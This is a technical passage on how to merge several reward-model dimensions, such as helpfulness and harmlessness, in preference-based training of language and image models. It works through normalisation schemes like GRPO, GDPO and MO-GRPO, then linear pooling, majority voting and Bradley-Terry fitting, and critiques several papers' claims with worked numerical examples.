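Centring removes the constant that a prompt adds to the scores of all its responses. The developer samples several responses to a prompt, averages their scores on one dimension, and subtracts that average from each score. Scores of 3 and 1 become 1 and −1, and so do scores of 0 and −2. This step is necessary for a nonlinear merging rule but not for a weighted sum. The average still depends on which responses the developer sampled. Subtracting the score of a fixed reference response instead avoids this problem.

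Rescaling equalises the spreads. With a running standard deviation, the steps for each dimension are:

1. For every prompt in the batch, compute the variance of the scores around that prompt's own mean.
2. Average these variances over the batch to get v_batch.
3. Update a running value, for example v ← 0.99v + 0.01v_batch.
4. Divide each score by √v.

The running value smooths out unusual batches, but it changes as the policy learns. Suppose training makes nearly all responses harmless and the harmlessness standard deviation falls from 4 to 1. The 2-point deficit in the opening example then counts as 2 standardised points instead of 0.5, and the ranking of the two responses reverses halfway through training. If the developer instead measures the standard deviation once, on responses from the starting model, and keeps that value fixed, each response's reward stays the same throughout training.

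Temperature fitting restores the meaning of the scores as log-odds. The developer takes comparisons that the reward model has not seen and finds the single number T that minimises the average of

−log σ((r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))/T).

If the model's score gaps are all 4 but raters choose the higher-scoring response only 73% of the time, the best divisor T is 4, because σ(4/4) ≈ 0.73. Dividing by T leaves the ranking and the accuracy unchanged. It corrects a model that exaggerates every gap by the same factor, but not one that is overconfident only on large gaps. The same method can convert a 0-or-1 check to log-odds. If raters prefer a passing response to a failing one 80% of the time, a pass should be worth logit(0.8), or about 1.4.

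Standardising and temperature fitting can give different results. In the opening example, if the harmlessness model exaggerates its score gaps fourfold and the helpfulness model is accurate, fitting temperatures gives +0.5, the same as standardising. If both models already match the raters' choices, both temperatures are 1 and the result stays at −0.25. Temperature fitting is the better correction for overconfidence, while standardising gives each dimension a similar influence over the sampled responses. Neither method measures how much people care about each dimension. If the developer fits the weights to overall judgements, the weights compensate for any fixed scale factor, because halving a score and doubling its weight leaves its contribution unchanged.

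Standardising may discard useful information in the spread of the scores. Bradley-Terry training keeps the gaps between a reward model's scores small when the model can't predict raters' choices well. Suppose one standard deviation corresponds to 1 in log-odds on helpfulness and 0.1 on humour. A response that is one standard deviation ahead wins 73% of comparisons on helpfulness and 52.5% on humour. Standardising gives both leads the same value, so the humour model, which predicts little better than chance, affects the merged score as much as the helpfulness model.

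### Why the right order is not enough

Developers could ignore most of these problems if only the ranking mattered. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their earlier paper, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue that order-consistency is enough. They suggest replacing Bradley-Terry training with an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning are then used as the score.

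They tested this in more than 12,000 runs with six base models, using existing reward models as simulated annotators. Each new reward model picked the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, although Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The experiments treated helpfulness and harmlessness as separate tasks, so each answer had only one score. The two simulated annotators also used different ranges, with plotted scores from about 2 to 9 for helpfulness and from 0 to 1.75 for harmlessness.

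The argument fails if the developer applies it to each dimension before merging. In the opening example, dividing the harmlessness scores by 4 preserves their order but reverses the merged ranking. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying one reward by a positive constant can change how GRPO ranks responses.

Standardising corrects for differences in units but not for nonlinear changes to the scale. For example, three responses might have helpfulness scores of 2, 1 and 0 and harmlessness scores of 1, 2 and 0. Both dimensions have a standard deviation of 1, and the first two responses tie on the sum. Squaring the harmlessness scores gives 1, 4 and 0. The harmlessness model is still order-consistent, but after standardising again, the second response leads the first by 0.44. Taking square roots instead also preserves the order, but the first response then leads by 0.43.

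Rankings on the separate dimensions determine the merged ranking only for pairs in which one response is at least as good on every dimension. When the dimensions disagree, the merged ranking depends on how large the gaps between scores are. Sun and colleagues' argument still applies to the merged score if the developer uses it for best-of-N sampling, but to rank responses correctly, a weighted sum needs scores whose gaps are in the right proportions. Merging is therefore a reason to learn calibrated probabilities, even though Sun and colleagues describe them as potentially harder to learn than correct rankings.

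Some methods deliberately discard the size of the gaps between scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, an algorithm that replaces the rewards in a group of answers with their ranks because a gap of 0.6 may mean different things in different places. This is reasonable for a single reward or a score that already combines the dimensions, but ranking each dimension before combining them would make a negligible lead on one cancel a huge lead on another.

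### Normalising each reward or normalising the sum

GRPO turns each answer's reward into an advantage: the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With several rewards, the developer can merge first and then normalise:

A = (R − mean(R)) / std(R), where R = Σ wᵢrᵢ,

or normalise each reward first and then merge:

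A = Σ wᵢ (rᵢ − mean(rᵢ)) / std(rᵢ).

The first version keeps the hidden weights wᵢsᵢ. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 4, a theorem by Ichihara and colleagues implies that the advantage has a correlation of 0.24 with the first reward and 0.97 with the second. In the second version, which they call MO-GRPO, both correlations are 0.71. On the translation task, Llama trained with MO-GRPO scored 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time.

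*GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization; Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same normalisation and then rescales the advantages over the whole batch, so that they do not grow with the number of rewards. Its main argument is that GRPO loses information. Suppose the model gives two answers and there are two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the answers' total rewards are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better answer now satisfies both criteria. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

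With equal weights, GDPO can't separate three answers that score 1, 1, 0 on the first reward and 0, 0, 1 on the second, although Liu and colleagues say it can. The two rewards sum to 1 for every answer, so their normalised values cancel exactly. A larger number of distinct advantages is also useful only if the distinctions reflect what people want.

The experiments compare GRPO and GDPO on three tasks. For tool calling, the researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1, and averaged the results of five runs. For mathematics, they trained three models to answer correctly within 4,000 tokens. For coding, they rewarded passing tests and correct answers of acceptable length. In some coding runs, they also rewarded code that ran without errors.

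| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tools, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tools, Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| Maths, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | AIME accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Maths, DeepSeek-R1 7B | AIME accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Maths, Qwen3 4B | AIME accuracy | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| Code, DeepSeek-R1 7B, two rewards | Codeforces tests passed | 68.1% | 71.2% |
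| Code, DeepSeek-R1 7B, three rewards | Codeforces tests passed | 69.5% | 69.4% |

GDPO looks best on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Across all five mathematics benchmarks, the two larger models were more accurate with GDPO than with GRPO in five comparisons, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. The paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" is therefore too strong for accuracy, though GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in every mathematics comparison. With three coding rewards, GDPO passed about as many tests as GRPO and had fewer errors and overlong answers. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation altogether was much worse for tool calling, where the 1.5B model never learned the required format.

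Normalising the scores also didn't ensure that lowering a reward's weight made the model prioritise it less. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often the 7B model's answers were too long, because keeping answers short is much easier than solving the problems. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

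The objection about noisy dimensions is more serious when the standard deviation comes from a handful of answers to one prompt. Suppose two answers to a harmless factual question score 3 and 1 on helpfulness, and 5.00 and 5.02 on harmlessness. Normalising within the group turns both gaps into 1.41, in opposite directions, so a meaningless difference of 0.02 cancels the difference in helpfulness. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that in general GDPO in effect weights a reward on each prompt by the inverse of its standard deviation within the group. They add that this matters mainly for continuous rewards such as reward model scores. For a 0-or-1 reward and four answers, the standard deviation is always 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four answers get the same reward.

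*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that, for a single reward, dividing by the standard deviation within a prompt has a benefit, because it works as an adaptive step size. But *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in the normalised update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, other things being equal, so halving the standard deviation quadruples that noise. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) multiplies each objective's weight by a factor that accounts for how far training has already saturated that objective. GDPO is the special case in which every factor is one.

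*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four failed attempts to use variants of GDPO and argues that normalisation diluted the correctness signal. These run logs are weak evidence because one variant was unstable and another ran out of memory. Using a batch-wide standard deviation would avoid amplifying tiny differences on individual prompts, but it isn't clearly better in practice. In a small control experiment with two rewards, Olaleye and colleagues found weak evidence that it led to lower training reward than GDPO's normalisation.

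Normalising within a group also makes the merged reward depend on the other answers sampled for the prompt. In the opening example, the first response wins by 0.5 if the other answers give standard deviations of 1 and 4, but loses by 0.25 if they give 1 and 1. No fixed score for each response can reproduce both orders. Normalising also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty, because dividing a prompt's rewards by s has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by s for that prompt. Freezing the standard deviation for each dimension avoids both effects and keeps the merged reward within the Bradley-Terry model.

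Rewards with equal spreads can still be correlated, and adding them then counts their shared variation more than once. Olaleye and colleagues remove the correlation before adding, a step called whitening. With three rewards for tool calling, their method had higher training reward than GDPO in all seven runs but slightly lower accuracy on new tasks. Whitening can also make a weight negative. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens once the correlation exceeds 0.55, and in a mathematics experiment the model learned to lower its format reward from 0.67 to 0.13. Olaleye and colleagues note that no correction is needed if the weights are meant to apply to the raw rewards.

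*ParetoSlider* merges the rewards even later. Golan and colleagues train image and video generators that take the desired weights as an input. They normalise each reward, compute a separate training loss for it, and only then take the weighted sum of the losses. They show that this differs from adding the normalised advantages first, because the loss limits extreme advantages. Suppose two equally weighted rewards have advantages of 2 and 0, and the loss limits advantages to between −1 and 1, then converts that range into a steering value from 0 to 1. Converted separately, the two advantages give steering values of 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. Averaging the advantages first gives 1, which converts to a steering value of 1, so the second reward has no moderating effect.

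The ParetoSlider paper tests its method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with one reward for photorealism and another for looking like a sketch. It compares the method with separate models trained on fixed weighted sums of the two rewards. Raising the sketch weight from 0 to 0.25 cut these models' photorealism score from 0.65 to 0.12, and raising it to 1 lowered the score only to 0.07, so the first quarter of the weight range produced about nine tenths of the drop. ParetoSlider's photorealism score was 0.62 at a sketch weight of 0.25 and 0.50 at equal weights, according to evaluators not used in training.

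Unlike those models, ParetoSlider also receives the weights as an input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when the rewards merge. A second experiment kept that input and changed only whether the losses or the rewards were merged. With equal weights, merging the losses blended the two styles, while merging the rewards first produced mostly realistic images. The fixed-weight models had drifted the other way, towards sketches, which unequal spreads alone would not predict.

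## Averaging preference probabilities: when the result stops being Bradley-Terry

Linear pooling merges the dimensions by taking the weighted arithmetic mean of their preference probabilities for each pair of responses:

P(a over b) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(a over b).

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the result is a valid probability. If a response wins 98% of comparisons on helpfulness and 50% on harmlessness, equal weights give it 74% overall. The rule needs only a probability for each pair, not scores. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) applies it to tables that list how often every option beats every other option on each criterion.

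Linear pooling describes a rater who draws one criterion at random for each comparison, with probability wᵢ, and judges by that criterion alone. Between A and B in the running example, this rater judges helpfulness half the time and almost always picks A. The other half of the time, the rater judges harmlessness, finds no difference and picks at random. This is an odd way for one person to choose, because someone who finds two answers equally harmless would normally then consider which is more helpful. Linear pooling is more plausible as a description of a group in which some people care only about helpfulness and others only about harmlessness.

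Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, study such a group, in which users belong to several types and each type has its own Bradley-Terry scores. Averaged over all users, the preference probabilities are a linear pool weighted by each type's share of the population. Each user keeps the same scores from one comparison to the next, so individual users are more consistent than the pool. Wu and colleagues use this consistency to separate the types. For each user they count every item's wins minus its losses, then they group users with similar counts and fit separate scores to each group. This only works if the dataset records which comparisons came from the same person.

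Linear pooling also happens when a developer trains one reward model on several datasets, each labelled for a different dimension, but the developer may not control the weights. Pukdee and colleagues define a response's preference probability in a dataset as the share of the pair's comparisons that it wins. Combining two datasets therefore weights each one by its share of the pair's comparisons, and these weights may differ from pair to pair. If A and B appear together three times as often in the helpfulness data as in the harmlessness data, the weights for this pair are 0.75 and 0.25, and A's pooled probability is 86% instead of 74%.

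### No single score fits the averages

With equal weights, linear pooling gives these probabilities in the running example:

| Pair | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Linear pool | Log-odds of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.741 | 1.05 |
| B over C | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.741 | 1.05 |
| A over C | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 4.00 |

The log-odds of A over B and of B over C sum to 2.10, but the log-odds of A over C are 4.00. The additivity test fails, so no single score reproduces all three probabilities. Given the first two probabilities, Bradley-Terry would require A to beat C 89.1% of the time instead of 98.2%.

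The test fails because linear pooling limits how much each dimension can contribute. A and B tie on harmlessness, so A's pooled probability of beating B cannot exceed 75%, and its log-odds cannot exceed log 3 (about 1.10), however much more helpful A is. A beats C on both dimensions, so its pooled probability of beating C can approach 100%, and the log-odds have no upper limit. The table below replaces the score gap of 4 in the running example with other values.

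| Score gap | Log-odds along the chain | Log-odds of A over C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.10 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 2.20 | 8.00 |

The mismatch is small when the score gaps are small, because the logistic function is almost a straight line near zero, σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4. Averaging the probabilities is then nearly the same as averaging the scores. If raters find most comparisons close on every dimension, the choice between linear pooling and a weighted sum makes little difference.

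The error can also go the other way. Suppose three responses have helpfulness scores of 8, 4 and 0 and are all equally harmless. The pooled probabilities for neighbouring responses are again 0.741, so the log-odds along the chain again add up to 2.10. But the first response beats the last only 75.0% of the time, which is log-odds of 1.10. Harmlessness adds only noise here, because the half of the comparisons that depend on it are settled at random.

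These two examples show that replacing the logistic curve with another fixed increasing curve, such as Thurstone's normal curve, cannot make linear pools fit a score in general. In both examples, each of the two steps along the chain has a probability of 0.741, but the direct probability is 0.982 in one and 0.750 in the other. Any model that uses a fixed increasing curve to turn score differences into probabilities has to give the same direct probability in both.

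The limit on each dimension's contribution has the advantage of making the pool less sensitive to errors in extreme probabilities. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that Bradley-Terry probabilities become more sensitive to one another as they approach 0 or 1. For example, if a beats b 99% of the time and b beats c 2% of the time, a should beat c 67% of the time. If a model learns 98% instead of 99% for the first pair, the predicted probability that a beats c falls to 50%. In a linear pool, an error of one percentage point on a dimension with a weight of one half changes the result by only half a percentage point.

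### Two equally weighted dimensions give the same winner as the sum

With two equally weighted dimensions, linear pooling always picks the same winner as the sum of the scores. Let s be the gap between responses a and b on one dimension and t the gap on the other. The pooled probability that a wins is (σ(s) + σ(t))/2, so the pool prefers a exactly when

σ(s) + σ(t) > 1.

Since 1 − σ(t) = σ(−t), this is the same as σ(s) > σ(−t). The logistic function is increasing, so this holds exactly when s > −t, or s + t > 0, which means that a has the higher total score. The same argument shows that the pool is tied exactly when the total scores are tied.

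In this case, the pooled probabilities therefore always agree with a ranking. The summed score is order-consistent with them, but no score is faithful to them unless they pass the additivity test. The two rules select the same response in best-of-N sampling but can lead to different policies under the KL-penalised objective.

The proof requires equal weights. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and harmlessness 0.4, and response a is 4 points more helpful than b but 8 points less harmless. The weighted sum favours b, since 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.8. The linear pool favours a, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.982 + 0.4 × 0.0003 = 0.589. Once a leads on helpfulness by more than log 5, about 1.6, no deficit on harmlessness can make it lose, because helpfulness alone contributes more than 0.5 to the probability. A developer who means to give helpfulness slightly more weight would in effect let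 it override harmlessness whenever one response is clearly more helpful.

Unequal weights can even make the averaged preferences cyclic, so that no ranking fits them. Take three responses with these scores for helpfulness and harmlessness: a = (2, 0), b = (0, 4) and c = (1, 2). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the linear pool prefers a to b 53.6% of the time, b to c 51.4% of the time and c to a 51.4% of the time. The weighted sum of the scores ranks them b, c, a, with totals of 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2.

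### Three equally weighted dimensions can produce a cycle

With three dimensions, cycles appear even when the weights are equal. Consider three responses with the following scores:

| Response | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A leads B by 2 points on two dimensions and trails by 4 on the third. Averaging A's probabilities of being preferred to B on each dimension gives (0.881 + 0.018 + 0.881)/3 = 0.593. The same calculation gives 0.593 for B over C and for C over A, so the averaged preferences form a cycle, even though all three responses have the same total score.

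The cycle arises because the logistic function flattens at large gaps. A deficit of 4 exactly cancels two leads of 2 when we add scores, but in probabilities the deficit subtracts only 0.48 relative to an even chance, while the two leads together add 0.76. Linear pooling therefore favours a response that wins modestly on most dimensions over one that wins heavily on a few.

The pool can disagree with the sum even when the summed scores are not tied. If we raise all three of A's scores by 0.3, the sum ranks A first, but C still beats A 56.8% of the time and the cycle remains. No score can then even be order-consistent with the pool, because any score ranks the responses and at least one of the three majority preferences contradicts that ranking.

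A developer who wants to keep such preferences can look for a mixture of responses instead of a single best one. A von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over the responses that wins at least half the time against every alternative, and every table of pairwise preferences has one. In the cycle above, it gives each response a probability of one third. Against A, this mixture wins (0.500 + 0.407 + 0.593)/3 = 50% of the time, counting A against itself as an even chance.

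Bhatia and colleagues question whether linear pooling, with or without cycles, matches how people weigh criteria. They give an example with two driving policies for an autonomous car, one designed for comfort and the other for speed. Overall, 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy to the fast one, but a majority prefers a half-and-half random mixture of the two to either one. Linear pooling does not allow this, because the mixture would beat the comfortable policy only 45% of the time, the average of 50% (when it drives comfortably too) and 40% (when it drives fast). They suggest that people like the mixture because it does acceptably on both criteria.

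Bhatia and colleagues' alternative lets a developer specify which combinations of win rates are acceptable, such as at least 40% on comfort and 40% on speed. The method finds the mixture of options whose worst-case results come closest to that target. They prove that every weighted average of the tables corresponds to some target, but some targets have solutions that no set of weights can recover. The figures in the driving example are illustrative, but they report a similar trend in a user study of driving policies, where their method's choice did better than the von Neumann winner in overall comparisons. This suggests that people's overall preferences are not always a linear pool of their preferences on each criterion.

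### Pooling over a menu of responses

Park and colleagues prove a theorem that appears to give linear pooling a matching reward. They start with a family of rules for merging N scores, controlled by an exponent α:

R(a) = (1/α) log((1/N) Σ exp(α rᵢ(a))).

At α = 0 the rule becomes the ordinary average. Raising α moves the merged score towards the highest of the dimensions' scores, and lowering α moves it towards the lowest.

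They also define a family of rules for merging probabilities. Each dimension gives a probability distribution over a menu of responses, where Pᵢ(a) is the probability of choosing a from the whole menu. The merged distribution is

P(a) ∝ (Σ Pᵢ(a)^α)^(1/α).

With α = 1 this is linear pooling, and with α = 0 it is geometric pooling.

Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, score each distribution by the log-probability it gives to the outcome that occurs. They show that the pool always scores at least as well as the average of its inputs when the exponent is between 0 and 1, inclusive, but can score worse for any exponent outside that range.

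Neither end of the range is always better. For A against B in the running example, the log-probabilities are:

| If the rater picks | Average of the two dimensions | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.36 | −0.30 | −0.13 |
| B | −2.36 | −1.35 | −2.13 |

Geometric pooling gives A a higher probability than linear pooling does, so it does better when the rater picks A and worse when the rater picks B. Linear pooling predicts this pair better on average if raters pick A less than about 82% of the time. The guarantee covers how well the pool predicts outcomes, not whether a single score can reproduce the pooled probabilities for different pairs.

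Park and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 connects the two families. It assumes the Plackett-Luce model, in which the probability of choosing a from a menu is

Pᵢ(a) = exp(rᵢ(a)) / Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ is the sum of exp(rᵢ) over the menu. The theorem states that merging the probabilities with exponent α gives the same distribution as merging the scores with exponent α and then applying Plackett-Luce. If this held for every pair, linear pooling would be representable, with the α = 1 rule supplying the score.

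To see what the proof needs, we can substitute the Plackett-Luce formula into the rule for merging probabilities:

P(a) ∝ (Σ Zᵢ^(−α) exp(α rᵢ(a)))^(1/α).

This matches the exponential of the merged score except for the factors Zᵢ^(−α) and a constant that cancels when we rescale. If all the Zᵢ are equal, those factors cancel too and the theorem holds. If they differ, each dimension gets an extra weight that depends on the menu. Only α = 0 works without equal Zᵢ, because the geometric mean combines them into one common factor.

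The proof, in Appendix H.4 of the paper, sets the constants equal on the grounds that the reward functions share a bound. The theorem refers to a common lower bound and the proof to a common upper bound, but neither guarantees equal constants. In the running example, both dimensions have scores from 0 to 4, but the constant is e⁴ + 2 = 56.6 for helpfulness and 2e⁴ + 1 = 110.2 for harmlessness. Linear pooling over the menu gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.730, 0.257 and 0.013, while the α = 1 rule for scores gives 0.655, 0.333 and 0.012.

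For a single menu, the problem is easy to fix. Preference data do not determine the constant in each dimension's scores, so a developer can subtract log Zᵢ from all of them. Every Zᵢ is then 1 and the theorem holds. But pairwise pooling uses a different menu for every pair, and the constants change with the menu:

| Menu | Constant for helpfulness | Constant for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55.6 | 109.2 |
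| B and C | 2.0 | 55.6 |
| A and C | 55.6 | 55.6 |

The ratio between the two constants differs in each row, so no single shift of the scores can make the constants equal for all three pairs. The theorem therefore does not show that the pairwise averages are representable.

The merging rules give noticeably different preferences, even though all of them agree on A over C:

| Rule | A over B | B over C | A over C | Representable |
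|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling of each pair | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.982 | No |
| Linear pooling over the menu A, B, C | 0.740 | 0.950 | 0.982 | Yes |
| Park and colleagues' score rule, α = 1 | 0.663 | 0.965 | 0.982 | Yes |
| Average of the scores | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.982 | Yes |

Scores can always represent the result of pooling over a menu within that menu, because each response's score can be the logarithm of its pooled probability. But the scores depend on which responses the developer put in the menu. Adding an exact copy of B raises the preference for A over B from 74.0% to 78.6%. The copy takes up more of the harmlessness distribution than of the helpfulness distribution, so harmlessness has less influence on the comparison between A and B.

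Using the score rule directly avoids this dependence on the menu, but the result depends on the unknown prompt constants unless α = 0. With α = 1, for example, subtracting 2 from every helpfulness score lowers the merged preference for A over B from 66.3% to 53.1%.

Setting α = 1 may also be a poor choice for scores. Park and colleagues justify their rules with six axioms from social choice theory. One of them, the Pigou-Dalton principle, favours a more equal distribution of the same total, whereas positive values of α favour a less equal one. With α = 1, scores of 4 and 0 merge to 3.3, while scores of 2 and 2 merge to 2. A very helpful but harmful answer would therefore beat one that is moderately good on both dimensions.

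At the other extreme, when α is minus infinity, the rule for probabilities becomes very sensitive to a single input. It takes the lowest probability for each answer and rescales them to sum to 1. Park and colleagues consider a group in which one person gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.6 and everyone else gives it 0.2, so the rule gives that answer 1/3. If the one person exaggerates and reports 0.87, the result rises to 0.6, however many others there are. With ten equally weighted inputs, the same exaggeration would move the linear pooling result only from 0.24 to 0.27. An overconfident reward model for one criterion would have the same effect as the person who exaggerates.

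Park and colleagues also use the pooled probabilities for training. For each prompt, their method pools the probabilities for two answers, samples a winner from the result, and trains the policy with Direct Preference Optimization. That loss assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, but the pooled preferences are guaranteed to follow Bradley-Terry only when α = 0 and each person's preferences follow it. Their experiment on several dimensions instead merges reward models for the accuracy, coverage and coherence of summaries. They show sample summaries for five values of α but do not measure which value works best.

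### Mixing preferences over whole lists

*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model directly on linear pools over menus. Its method, λ-DPO, takes several responses to each prompt and, for each dimension, a preference distribution over those responses. It averages these distributions with weights λ and trains the policy to match the average. Each response's score is β log(π/π0), as in ordinary Direct Preference Optimization, and the model's distribution over the list is proportional to the exponential of that score.

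In the running example, the target with equal weights is again 0.730, 0.257 and 0.013. If the starting model gives all three responses the same probability and β = 1, this target is also the trained policy. Tossing a coin to decide whether the helpfulness or harmlessness specialist answers would give the same policy. Training on the average score would give 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so mixing the lists makes the unhelpful response B more than twice as likely.

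The training loss is a cross-entropy, which is linear in the target distribution, so averaging the distributions gives the same loss as averaging the separate losses for each dimension. The paper's method draws λ at random during training, but the policy in the published loss does not receive λ as an input, so drawing it uniformly has the same expected loss as fixing equal weights. The paper also describes changing λ after training to suit a user's priorities, but a policy without that input cannot respond to the change.

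The experiments use UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates several responses to each prompt on four dimensions. They compare λ-DPO with ordinary DPO by accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | DPO average | λ-DPO average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 36.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.5% | 61.5% |

Most of this improvement probably comes from using whole lists instead of pairs. The smallest Llama model averaged between 45.5% and 45.8% when trained on lists with all the weight on one dimension, depending on the dimension. Mixing all four equally raised the average only to 46.2%. Equal mixing raised accuracy on WSC273, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, by at least 4 points, or 11 of its 273 questions, but lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, by more than 3 points.

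The researchers also fitted a model that predicts downstream accuracy from λ and used it to sample promising weights more often, which raised the average to 46.8%, mainly by recovering most of the loss on ARC. Because the loss is linear in λ, sampling the weights this way has the same expected loss as fixing them at their mean. The results don't show that linear pooling is the better way to merge dimensions, because the paper does not compare it with averaging the scores and none of these benchmarks measures which responses people prefer overall.

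### Majority voting

Majority voting is linear pooling with rounding before and after. It rounds each dimension's probability to 1 if that dimension favours the first response and to 0 if it favours the second. It then averages these votes with equal weights and rounds the average, so the response with more votes is labelled as preferred.

The first rounding makes the result independent of each dimension's scale, but it discards how far one response leads the other on each dimension. The second rounding also discards the difference between a narrow majority and a unanimous vote.

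Majority voting does not prevent cycles. In the three-way example, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Linear pooling gave each of these preferences a probability of 59.3%, but majority voting makes each one certain. A reward model trained on all three labels could fit at most two of them.

*BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses majority voting to train image generators. Four automatic scorers vote on each pair of images. HPS and PickScore predict which image people would choose, CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the fourth rates aesthetic quality. The winning image becomes the preferred example for Direct Preference Optimization. In the paper's formula, a 2–2 split gives a label of zero, so the pair has no effect on training, but the accompanying text assigns the win to the second image.

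They compared majority voting with three other ways of choosing the label: adding the raw scores, standardising the scores before adding them, and picking a scorer at random at each training step. Picking at random corresponds to linear pooling of the unrounded votes, because each label comes from one randomly drawn criterion. The table shows how often each trained model's images scored higher than those of the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

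| Labelling rule | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7% | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 52.1% |
| Random scorer | 83.8% | 56.2% | 49.2% | 38.0% | 56.8% |
| Sum of standardised scores | 84.3% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 62.2% | 62.3% |
| Majority vote | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% | 74.3% |

Majority voting did best on all four measures. Standardising the scores closed much of the gap between the raw sum and majority voting, which fits the earlier point about hidden weights. Most of the remaining gap comes from CLIP, where it is 36 points, compared with 1 point on HPS.

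Other results make it hard to credit the voting rule for all of this. A model trained only on CLIP's labels won 57.9% of comparisons on CLIP, about 20 points less than the model trained on majority votes. A model trained only on PickScore's labels won 43.8% on PickScore, so it got worse by the measure it was trained on. If training on a scorer's labels can lower that scorer's ratings, differences between the labelling rules may partly reflect noise in the training.

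BalancedDPO also changes the training procedure by replacing the reference model with the current model every 100 steps. Without these updates, majority voting had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO for image models, trained on human labels, on CLIP (60.9% vs. 57.2%) and aesthetics (53.9% vs. 52.9%), but a lower one on HPS (63.0% vs. 70.7%) and PickScore (47.1% vs. 56.2%). Tamboli and colleagues nevertheless claim that majority voting alone still outperformed ordinary DPO.

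The comparison with adding scores is also narrow. All four rules reduce each pair to a single winner, so even the summed scores lose their margins before training. The experiment does not test a policy trained on the summed score itself. The same four scorers supply both the votes and the final ratings, with no separate human evaluation. The evidence comes from image models, and Tamboli and colleagues leave helpfulness and safety in language models as a possible extension.

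## Turning pooled probabilities into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, but a linear pool gives only a probability for each pair. Usually no set of scores reproduces those probabilities. A developer who wants to keep linear pooling can fit the closest Bradley-Terry scores, reward each response for its average win rate against a set of opponents, or train a policy on the pairwise probabilities without any score.

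### Fitting Bradley-Terry scores anyway

The simplest approach is to train a reward model with the usual loss, using the pooled probabilities as targets. In the running example, the targets are 0.741 for A over B, 0.741 for B over C and 0.982 for A over C. By symmetry, the best scores have the form s, 0 and −s. If all three pairs are equally common, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

σ(s) + σ(2s) = 0.741 + 0.982,

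so s is about 1.32. The answer changes with the mix of pairs:

| Comparisons in the data | Scores of A, B, C | Fitted A over B | Fitted A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A–B and B–C | 1.05, 0, −1.05 | 0.741 | 0.891 |
| All pairs equally often | 1.32, 0, −1.32 | 0.789 | 0.934 |
| A–C ten times as often as the others | 1.75, 0, −1.75 | 0.852 | 0.971 |

People's preferences are the same in every row. If the starting model gives A and C equal probability and β = 1, the trained policy favours A over C by 8 to 1 in the first row, 14 to 1 in the second and 33 to 1 in the third. If a reward could represent the pooled probabilities, the mix of pairs would not matter, as long as the comparisons linked all the responses and the developer had enough data.

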